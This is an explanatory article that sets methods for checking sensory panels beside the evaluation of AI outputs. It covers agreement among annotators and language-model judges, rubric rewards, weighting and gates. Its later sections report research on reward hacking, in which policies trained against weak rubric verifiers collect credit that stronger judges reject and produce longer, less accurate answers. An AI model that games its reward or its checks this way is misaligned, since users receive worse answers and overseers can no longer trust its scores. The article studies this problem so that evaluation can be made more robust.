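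A term can succeed despite an interaction. Ten of the 14 successful terms also had one, including "salty". The gels with added salt still scored clearly higher for saltiness, so the panellists probably disagreed more about how much saltier those gels were than about which gels were salty.

Differences in sample preparation can also cause poor repeatability, according to *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation*. In *Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling*, Talens, Lago and colleagues (2024) had a panel of eight score plant-based meatballs on terms that included outer colour. The meatballs came in tomato sauce, so the researchers set a standard way of dabbing it off with a napkin. If some meatballs had kept more sauce than others, their scores would have varied even with a well-trained panel and an attribute as concrete as colour.

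### Annotators and language-model judges

The same checks work on people and models that score AI outputs. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) applied most of them to ChatInvent, an assistant the drug company AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan their synthesis. Five experts scored its answers to 30 questions, choosing one of three labels for each of four dimensions. Five of the questions appeared twice, and the experts gave the same label both times in 82% of cases.

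Agreement between experts varied widely by dimension. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence (whether the assistant kept to its intended tasks). Reporting only the pooled kappa of 0.54 would have hidden this difference.

The low figures have different explanations. For relevancy and clarity, the experts' majority vote never gave an answer the lowest label, so kappa was low partly because the answers hardly varied in either quality. For scope adherence, one expert marked a single answer "Below Target" and another expert marked 13. They evidently disagreed about where the target was, which is a problem with the definition.

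Granqvist and colleagues then ran four language models as judges, three times each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were very repeatable, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.91 between runs, while GPT-5 was less repeatable, at 0.76. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a judge is right, since a model that always picks the second answer is perfectly repeatable when the order stays the same.

Gemini agreed best with the experts overall, but it was stricter than their majority on completeness in all seven cases where they differed, and more generous on clarity in all four. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all seven completeness errors would go the same way less than 2% of the time, but the four clarity errors could easily be chance. Running Gemini more times would not remove a consistent error.

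The judge may not have been wrong about completeness. In four of the seven cases, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column that the instructions required. In two of those, an expert had noticed the same omission and still called the answer complete. The judge applied the written rule, while the experts considered whether the answer was useful, so the developer has to decide which standard should define "complete".

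Granqvist and colleagues then set aside 20 of the scored questions as a source of examples and added eight of them to the judge's prompt. This raised the judge's match with the experts from 0.80 to 0.86 on the other ten questions, though that is a small test. Across all 30 questions, including the 20 set aside for examples, the judge was still too strict on completeness in five cases, down from seven.

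One check used a program instead of a judge to compare the software tools ChatInvent had used with the ones each question required. On 70 further questions, ChatInvent used the right tools 90% of the time, but the judge rated only 43% of its answers complete. Scoring tool use and completeness separately showed that the assistant often did the work correctly but left results out of its answer, which a single quality score would not have shown.

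### Deciding what to fix

| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor fails and the others pass | That person misunderstands the scale or misses the attribute | Retrain that person with reference samples |
| Assessors agree on the order but use different ranges | Scoring habits | Rescale the scores or use comparisons |
| Assessors repeat their own scores but order the outputs differently | They understand the term differently | Redefine the term |
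| Assessors still disagree, and their remarks concern different features | The term covers several attributes | Split the term |
| Scores are inconsistent for something a program can count | People count badly | Measure it by program |
| Nobody can tell the outputs apart | The outputs may not differ | Test outputs made to differ, and drop the attribute if people still can't |

According to the table, "yeast" should be split into yeast and cheese. Scope adherence needs a clearer definition and should probably be split too, because "Below Target" and "Above Target" are opposite faults that don't belong on one scale of quality. "Broth" may only need gels that differ more. An attribute that is useless for the developer's purpose isn't worth scoring, even if it is perceptible and passes every check.

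Excluding an assessor because of how it changes the results makes false positives more likely. In *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability of Its Combination*, one of 12 panellists had relatively poor repeatability. When the researchers left out that person's scores, the differences in dark fruit aroma became significant, and they cite this as a reason for the exclusion. The panellist may well have been unreliable, but it is safer to set the standard for exclusion before looking at the outputs' scores.

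### When everyone makes the same mistake

An attribute can pass all three checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose each accuracy rating is the sum of three independent terms: the answer's true accuracy, the assessor's own random error, and a bonus that every assessor gives to long answers. If true accuracy and error each have a variance of 1 and there is no bonus, two assessors' ratings correlate at 1/2, and each assessor's ratings correlate with true accuracy at 1/√2, or 0.71.

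If the bonus for length now has a variance of 2, the correlation between assessors rises to 3/4, because they share the bonus as well as the truth. Each assessor's correlation with true accuracy falls to 1/√4, or 0.50, and averaging many assessors' scores would raise that correlation only to 1/√3, or 0.58. Discrimination also improves, because the analysis of variance treats any difference that assessors consistently report as a difference between the answers.

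ISO's definition of bias has the same problem. It compares an assessor's scores with the true score when that is known, and otherwise with the panel's average. Without a true score, a bias that everyone shares is zero by definition, and if all but one assessor are swayed by length, the one who ignores it appears biased. Retraining that person towards the average, or removing them, would raise agreement but make the ratings worse. In the kettle example, if Ben had also reversed the scale, Ana would have disagreed with everyone else despite being the only one who was right.

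Detecting a shared bias therefore requires outputs whose true values come from outside the panel. To test for the length bonus, a developer can take answers with a known number of false claims, add harmless padding to half of them, and check whether the padded ones score higher for accuracy. Mixing a few such answers into ordinary work every month would also reveal drift, a gradual change in how a panel scores the same thing. The same answers can test a language-model judge whenever its developer updates the model.

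## Turning attribute judgements into a reward

Trained assessors might report that an answer about descaling a kettle is complete, rather cold in tone and slightly too long. To train a policy on these judgements, the developer has to combine them into a single number, which means deciding how much each attribute counts.

### Ways to use the judgements

A multi-output reward model is like an ordinary reward model, except that its last layer produces a separate score for each attribute instead of a single score. Training reduces the squared difference between each score and the assessors' rating for that attribute. The developer then combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum, and can change the weights in that sum without retraining the model. The developer can also see which attribute caused a low reward. The main drawback is that the attributes are the same for every prompt, even though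 some, such as whether the response includes rinsing instructions, matter for a question about cleaning a kettle but not for a request for a poem.

A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, and a verifier decides whether the response meets each one. Users and experts can read the criteria and dispute them. But each response takes extra computation to score, and someone has to write good criteria for thousands of prompts.

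The developer can also keep the preference label and ask the user which features decided it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* tests this with a game about choosing mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour and smell. The user picks one of two mushrooms, compares them on individual features, and says which features mattered. The method assumes that the other features didn't matter in this comparison, so it swaps their values to create new pairs with the same winner. For example, if someone prefers a light, safe mushroom to a heavy, poisonous one because of the poison, they should also prefer a heavy, safe mushroom to a light, poisonous one. If five differing features went unmentioned, one answer yields up to 31 extra pairs.

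These extra pairs separate features that happened to occur together, which ordinary labels can't do. In simulations, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than preference labels alone, especially when few features mattered. Real users did not find it significantly more effort. However, the simulated rewards were weighted sums of the features, which suited the method. Swapping features is also harder in text, because someone has to rewrite a cold answer warmly without changing anything else.

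### Computing a rubric reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the verifier marks criterion i as true of the response and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. The formula also limits R to between 0 and 1, so a total below zero counts as zero. The table shows the scores of three answers to "How do I descale a kettle, and how often should I do it?"

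| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a method that removes limescale | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says how often to do it | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says to rinse the kettle | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false claim | −4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The positive weights add up to 10. Answer A earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and answer B earns (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Answer C, which recommends cooking oil, earns (3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.1. A policy trained on this rubric would learn to leave out how often to descale the kettle rather than risk a false claim about it. If the false claim had a weight of −2, B would earn 0.8, and the policy would learn to say how often to descale even at the risk of being wrong.

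Yes-or-no criteria are popular partly because judges apply them consistently. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which replacing rating scales with yes-or-no questions raised agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. But *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) suggests that the content of the criteria matters more than their format. With six handwritten checks, the judge accepted 96% to 98% of correct reports and rejected every flawed one, whether it answered the checks as a list, read them as a paragraph or scored each from 1 to 5. With an automatically generated checklist, it accepted at most 4% of the correct reports.

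Judges did differ when they had only a general scale from 1 to 5 and a report needed a 5 to pass. Three Claude models of increasing size passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. These pass rates apparently reflected how readily each model gives top scores, much as Ana and Ben's warmth ratings partly reflected their scoring habits.

### Splitting criteria between a program and a model

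Some rubric criteria are measurable and others need judgement, so it makes sense to check them differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images.

Suppose the question is what time a clock in a picture shows, and one criterion is that the response gives the time as 3:40. A language model copies out the time given in the response, and a program compares it with the stored answer. The language model never sees the stored answer, because it might copy that instead. Another criterion might be that the response explains the position of the hands. No program can check this reliably, so a language-model judge compares the explanation with a reference text and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't see the picture, because it might work out the time and credit a response that never gave it.

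The program has to check a value, not an opinion. If the language model output "true" for "the response describes the clock correctly" and the program only checked for the word "true", the program would add nothing to the model's judgement.

Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on each of three datasets, once with the rubrics and once with a reward that checked only the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Checking only the final answer raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, and the rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points beyond the gain of about 3 or 4 points from checking the final answer. The rubric system also made other changes, such as rescaling scores, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of using a program.

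Yu and colleagues isolated the program's effect in a separate test of 1,000 faulty responses, including some that discussed the problem but never gave a final answer. On those unfinished responses, the system wrongly gave credit for 11.5% of the criteria with the program, and 15.1% when the language model judged everything. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would have shown no reason to use the program. The language model also needed training for its part of the work, because it handled only 72% of criteria correctly beforehand.

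In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a similar split to train a model that rewrites search queries. A program measured whether the new query found passages containing the answer. A judge scored the query on four criteria drawn from experts' explanations of about 100 examples, such as whether it kept the user's meaning. The combined reward improved search results by up to 6% over simpler rewards. One reason is that the training algorithm compares several rewrites of the same query and learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. Rewrites earned different combined rewards in 44% of these groups, compared with 6.5% for a yes-or-no reward.

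The developer also has to decide how much the program's checks count. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do banking work, splits the reward for its longer tasks equally between program checks and the rubric. With this split, if a task has two checks and ten equally weighted criteria, each check counts five times as much as each criterion, which the developer may not have intended.

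### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Experts can't write rubrics for every prompt, so developers often ask a language model to write them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary preference labels to train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them.

The writer and judge models first imitate existing examples. Xu and colleagues then hold the writer fixed and reward the judge for choosing the response that people preferred. Next they hold the judge fixed and reward the writer for rubrics that lead the judge to the right choice, and the cycle repeats. Training the judge first matters because the writer's rewards don't reflect which rubrics are useful if the judge is poor. Average accuracy on ten sets of comparisons was 58.9% for an untrained model, 70.1%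 for a system trained only by imitation and 74.8% for the full method. Reversing the order of training lowered the full method's accuracy to 72.4%.

Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table compares this policy with others trained from the same base model using different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) |
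|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| One overall score (Skywork) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Several attribute scores (ArmoRM) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Learned rubrics | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

IFEval and InfoBench test whether a model follows instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers its answers. The checklist row uses the method from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which extracts a checklist from each instruction and scores responses against it with both AI judges and programs. It was the only method in that study to improve scores on all five benchmarks. In the table, checklists beat the overall score on following instructions but lose to it on general preference, so the paper's title is too strong for these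 results.

Learned rubrics beat the overall score on all four benchmarks. However, the reward models had different training data and many of the figures come from earlier work, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using a rubric. Separate attribute scores don't guarantee a better policy, since ArmoRM beat the overall score only on InfoBench.

Learned rubrics can also inherit faults in the labels, because the rubric writer is rewarded when the judge agrees with people's choices. If people favour long answers, a criterion such as "covers the topic thoroughly" will help the judge even when the extra text is useless. However, a developer can read and remove that criterion, which isn't possible with a single score.

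### Preference mapping

Food companies use preference mapping to connect a trained panel's descriptions of products with what consumers like.

A trained panel scores each product on every attribute. An analyst condenses these scores into principal components, combinations of attributes that capture as much of the variation between products as possible. If the sweeter sauces in a set are also less bitter, one component might run from bitter to sweet. The analyst then uses regression to predict each consumer's liking from the products' positions on the first two components. *Sensory characteristics and consumer segmentation of fried sweetpotato for expanded markets* contrasts this with the traditional method, which averages liking across consumers first, as if they all had the same taste.

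An average can hide large differences between consumers. *Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps* divided consumers into three groups. In one group (23% of consumers), liking rose with saltiness and a greasy feel in the mouth. The largest group (46%) liked crispiness, and the remaining 31% disliked an oily aroma and dark edges. A single set of weights would not describe any group's preferences well.

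Preference maps don't always show which attributes explain liking. In *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces*, one group liked brown, coarse sauces and disliked lumpy, salty ones, but no attribute was significantly related to liking in the other two groups. A map can also leave out something important. In *Consumer Preference of Traditional Korean Soy Sauce (Ganjang)*, the first two components captured only 51.3% of the variation between 36 soy sauces.

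A simple regression also treats more of an attribute as always better or always worse, which is wrong for salt or speaking speed. Curved functions can represent an ideal amount between too little and too much, but *Liking Product Landscape* reports that analysts seldom use them.

AI developers can connect trained assessors' scores with users' choices in the same way, by fitting the weights with a version of the Bradley–Terry rule:

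P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖΔₖ))

where Δₖ is the difference between the responses in attribute k and wₖ is its weight. Suppose that users choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time when the difference is one point. The weight for warmth is then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If they choose an answer with one extra missing part only 27% of the time, the weight for missing parts is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Users will therefore forgive one missing part in exchange for two points of warmth. If an answer is only one point warmer and lacks one part, the total is −0.5, and the formula predicts that 38% of users will choose it.

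Developers have an advantage over food companies because they can generate thousands of varied outputs. They can fit weights for the attributes directly, without condensing them into two components, and test the weights on held-out pairs. They can also include length in the regression and then leave it out of the reward, which makes the weight on completeness less likely to reflect users' preference for long answers.

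But users' knowledge limits how good the fitted weights can be. If users can't recognise false claims, the regression will give false claims a weight near zero. The developer has to set the weights for accuracy and safety some other way.

### Fixed, fitted and context-dependent weights

Fixed weights are easy to explain, but equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may score good and bad responses further apart on some criteria than on others. If its scores run from 0 to 1 for accuracy but only from 0.6 to 0.8 for tone, accuracy has five times as much influence on the ranking under equal weights. Rescaling the scores fixes this, as it does for assessors who use different ranges, unless the variation within the narrow range is mostly noise.

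Fitted weights come from data such as users' choices. Some developers have instead searched for the weights that do best on a benchmark, which makes the benchmark a poor test of the result. With context-dependent weights, a small network sets the weights for each prompt. This makes sense in principle, since warmth matters more in a message of condolence than in an appliance manual. A rubric written for each prompt has much the same effect, because it gives irrelevant criteria a weight of zero.

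Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, compared several of these methods on safety. A large language model rated responses on ten rules, such as respect for privacy, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict the ratings. They noticed that rules with more varied ratings were worse at picking the response people preferred. The usual measure of this variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

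where p is the share of responses that get each rating. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−H/2). If one rule fails 10% of responses and another fails half, their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69. If these are the only two rules, they get 55% and 45% of the weight.

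| Method | Accuracy with one base model | Accuracy with another |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Ten rules, random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Ten rules, weights chosen by a network | 86.0% | Not reported |
| Ten rules, ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

ENCORE did best with both base models, and it needs no training beyond the ten-rule model. The network that chose weights for each prompt gained only half a point over equal weights, and personal weights brought a similarly small gain in the PRISM data. But the table also shows that such comparisons are unstable. With the second base model, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points, almost as much as ENCORE gained over equal weights with the first. Most of ENCORE's gain with the first base model came from one of five sets of test questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to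 91.9%, while it rose by no more than 2 points on any other set.

The theory behind ENCORE is also weaker than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues prove that training gives little weight to a rule whose ratings don't distinguish better responses from worse ones, but a rule can have high entropy and still distinguish them perfectly. In a dataset of pairs, half the responses are preferred and half rejected, so a perfect yes-or-no rule would give "yes" to the preferred half and "no" to the rest, which is the highest entropy such a rule can have.

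ENCORE's entropy-based weights may work for safety because serious violations are rare, so a good rule passes most responses and fails a few. But in HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings varied the most and had one of the highest kappas, so the same weighting would probably penalise one of the best attributes. For most qualities, it is safer to base the weights on users' choices and on whether assessors can repeat their scores.

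### When one failure should sink the whole

A weighted sum lets a strength make up for any weakness. Without the penalty for false claims, the answer that recommends cooking oil would score 0.5 for saying how often to use a method that doesn't work and reminding the reader to rinse. Moderate weights can't fully fix this, because a long rubric contains many easy points.

*Bank-World* handles essential requirements with a gate:

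R = G × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where G is 1 if the response meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If naming a working method is mandatory, the cooking-oil answer earns nothing. Yu and colleagues use a slightly stricter gate that also closes when a response only partly meets two essential criteria. The formula for creaminess is a gentler version of the same idea, since multiplying thickness by smoothness means that a very rough food can't be creamy however thick it is.

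Gates make the verifier's mistakes more harmful. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* calculates that if a response must pass ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, only about 60% of correct responses will pass them all. Gates can also hide progress. If a policy has a 10% chance of passing and writes eight responses to a prompt, all eight will fail 43% of the time. They then all get zero reward, so the policy can't learn which was closest to passing. Bansal and colleagues avoid this with gates that reduce a score without zeroing it. A search query that loses the user's meaning keeps at least 40% of its score for finding the right passages.

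Sometimes a failure should cancel only the criteria that depend on it. If an answer's method for descaling a kettle doesn't work, its advice on how often to descale is useless, but its clear layout can still earn credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps these dependencies as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score accordingly. This is more precise than a gate, but the graph has to be correct. A full gate is best for the few requirements that a verifier can check reliably and no other merit could outweigh, such as a safe dose of a medicine.

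### Breakdowns against overall judgements

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that detailed feedback can produce a worse reward model than a single score, even though it contains more information.

The researchers used about 5,000 generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum. With the same number of training images, the model trained on overall ratings predicted people's ratings better. Its advantage was larger when the labelling budget was fixed, because the researchers assumed that each attribute cost as much to label as the overall rating.

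The gap almost disappeared when people compared images that the two kinds of model had picked. They preferred the overall model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Judging all eight attributes of image quality took people 186 seconds in total, compared with 53 seconds for an overall judgement, so it took about 3.5 times as long rather than the assumed eight times.

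Collins and colleagues' second experiment, which replaced human ratings with an artificial rule based on three attributes, helps explain the result. A model given those three attributes beat one trained on the overall score, and extra attributes added little. A model given only the wrong attributes did much worse. In the first experiment, nobody knew which attributes people cared about, and an AI system supplied the attribute scores. The study is therefore better evidence against guessing at attributes than against asking trained people about well-chosen ones.

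In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison with human ratings of text. A reward model trained on all five HelpSteer2 attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the other four attributes clearly didn't help on this test. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on preference labels gave 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment. That supports collecting two kinds of overall judgement, but not necessarily more attributes. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked.

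Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out people's reasons before choosing a response, but these scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a similar model that gave only the choice. A short list of deciding features may be easier to learn from than free text.

More recently, Xu and colleagues had the same language model judge pairs of answers with and without a rubric that another model had written. The rubric raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. On precise instructions, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, but on ordinary conversations where one answer was clearly better, it fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric can help the judge notice requirements it would otherwise overlook, but it can also distract the judge from an obvious difference.

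Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, also found that checklists tended to help when judges used them selectively to compare two responses, but helped less consistently when judges scored one response at a time.

The strongest result against rubrics comes from a test of legal writing described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, and direct comparisons 0.91. The rubric is not the only possible cause of the gap, because comparing two documents is also easier than scoring one alone. A fairer test would have experts compare documents with the rubric in front of them.

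Bad criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, and another in which replacing generated rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by about 27%. Similarly, in the text-to-image study, the wrong attributes were worse than an overall label.

### Choosing an overall label, a breakdown or both

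A developer can make the choice with a small trial before paying for a full dataset:

1. List any failures that would make an output unacceptable however much users liked it. These need separate checks, by a program where possible, because an overall label can't guarantee that they will count enough.
2. Have users choose between a few hundred varied pairs of outputs, with several users for each pair. Have trained assessors describe the same outputs, and drop any attribute that they can't judge reliably.
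3. Fit weights to half of the pairs and use them to predict users' choices on the other half. Compare the result with a reward model trained on overall labels that cost the same. If describing a pair takes 3.5 times as long as choosing, the overall model should get 3.5 times as many labels.
4. Test both on pairs where a visible cue, such as length, conflicts with the quality.

If the attributes predict users' choices about as well as the overall model does, the breakdown is better because the developer can inspect and correct it. This is likely for instructions with explicit requirements. The overall label is enough if the overall model predicts clearly better and passes the test with misleading cues, and there are no essential requirements to enforce. That may be the case for jokes.

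Using both makes sense when the overall model predicts better but falls for misleading cues, or when some failures are unacceptable. The reward can then be

R = G × (λ × B + (1 − λ) × O)

where G is the gate, B is the score from the breakdown, O is the overall score and λ sets the balance between them. The developer has to convert O to a range from 0 to 1 first, because a raw reward score has no absolute meaning. Suppose B is 0.7, O is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. The reward is 0.8 if the output meets every essential requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The developer can choose λ by trying several values on pairs held back from the fitting, including those with misleading cues. If the best value is close to 0 or 1, one of the two scores is adding little and may not be worth its cost.

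## What happens when a model is trained against the criteria

A trial on existing outputs can show that a set of criteria predicts what people prefer. Bansal and colleagues, for example, checked their rubric against experts' held-out labels, then used the same rubric and judge throughout training. But training shifts the policy's outputs towards whatever earns a high reward, including kinds of answer that were too rare to affect the trial.

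### Why a good predictor can fail

Here is an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer about descaling a kettle. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's true quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 if the answer mentions every item on a checklist, however badly. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model, each kind of answer ends up with a share proportional to

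share before training × exp(reward / β)

| Kind of answer | True quality | Reward | Share before training | Share after mild training (β = 0.1) | Share after heavy training (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Mentions everything, mostly wrong | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

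Before training, the reward correlates with true quality at 0.82, so it would pass most trials. Mild training improves the answers, but heavy training makes them worse than they were at the start, because the worst kind of answer has the highest reward.

Errors about high-scoring outputs therefore do the most damage, and rubrics are often least reliable on those outputs. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics that a language model had written from the prompt alone. The rubrics picked the better response in 66% of pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Many of the stronger model's responses probably met the same criteria and so tied.

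### Credit that stronger judges reject

Reward hacking is when a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tracked it while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medicine and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

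Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training. On the original model's responses, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, and the strong verifier agreed with it on 92% in both.

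The researchers then calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

A new credit is a criterion that the training verifier marks as met at the current check but did not mark as met at the previous one. The table gives an example for one answer about a kettle.

| Criterion | Weight | Training verifier at the last check | Training verifier now | Panel judges who accept it now |
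|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a method that removes limescale | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Says how often to do it | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Says to rinse the kettle | 2 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Says to unplug the kettle first | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 |

The new credits have a total weight of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The credit for rinsing, with a weight of 2, is the only one that all three judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 50%.

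| Subject | Exploitation rate with the weak verifier | Exploitation rate with the strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The verifier's random errors wouldn't explain what happened to the scores, though they could explain the rise in the rate, because they would make up a larger share of the new credits as the policy ran out of real improvements. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while the verifier's own score kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion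 parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation with the weak verifier.

The figures for the strong verifier are harder to interpret because it may have been right about some of the credits the panel rejected. On a separate set of responses labelled by human experts, it matched the experts about as well as each panel judge did. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

### Rewriting criteria that verifiers get wrong

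The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited cases by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response didn't state. In 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Clearer wording should therefore help with either verifier.

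| Cause | Original criterion | Response that wrongly passes | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | Names a method and explains why it works | "Boil white vinegar and water in the kettle." | Two criteria: "Names vinegar or citric acid" and "States that acid dissolves limescale" |
| Unstated content | Makes clear that the kettle needs rinsing | "Make sure no taste of vinegar remains." | Contains an instruction to rinse the kettle, which the verifier must quote |
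| Loose matching | Discusses how often to descale | "Descale your kettle regularly." | Recommends an interval of one to three months ("regularly" doesn't count) |

A program can check that the quoted words appear in the response. The wording of lists matters too. In this study, the judges were told that one example is enough to meet a criterion containing "such as" or "including", so a rubric writer who wants all the examples has to avoid those words.

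Splitting a compound criterion makes it easier to judge but lets the policy earn partial credit by satisfying only the easier half. If both halves are essential, a gate can withhold credit unless both pass.

### A better score for a worse answer

Better verification didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the policy trained on medicine with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

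| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for what a response should contain, and only 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. For safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, the share of criteria met rose from 26% to 60%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

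When a tasting form omits an attribute, assessors may include it in another rating, so it can still affect the scores. But an attribute missing from a yes-or-no rubric has no effect if the verifier applies the rubric correctly. If the rubric doesn't mention long-windedness, for example, the policy can become more long-winded without losing reward, and it will if longer answers meet more of the listed criteria.

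However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medicine, but it counts against long responses. The number of false claims rose during training, but responses that met more of the "should contain" criteria did not have a higher proportion of false claims. The drop in correctness may therefore come mostly from responses making more claims. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

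### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed emergency. The researchers trained policies on the same criteria combined in different ways. They measured coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria held out from training).

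| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with responses 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
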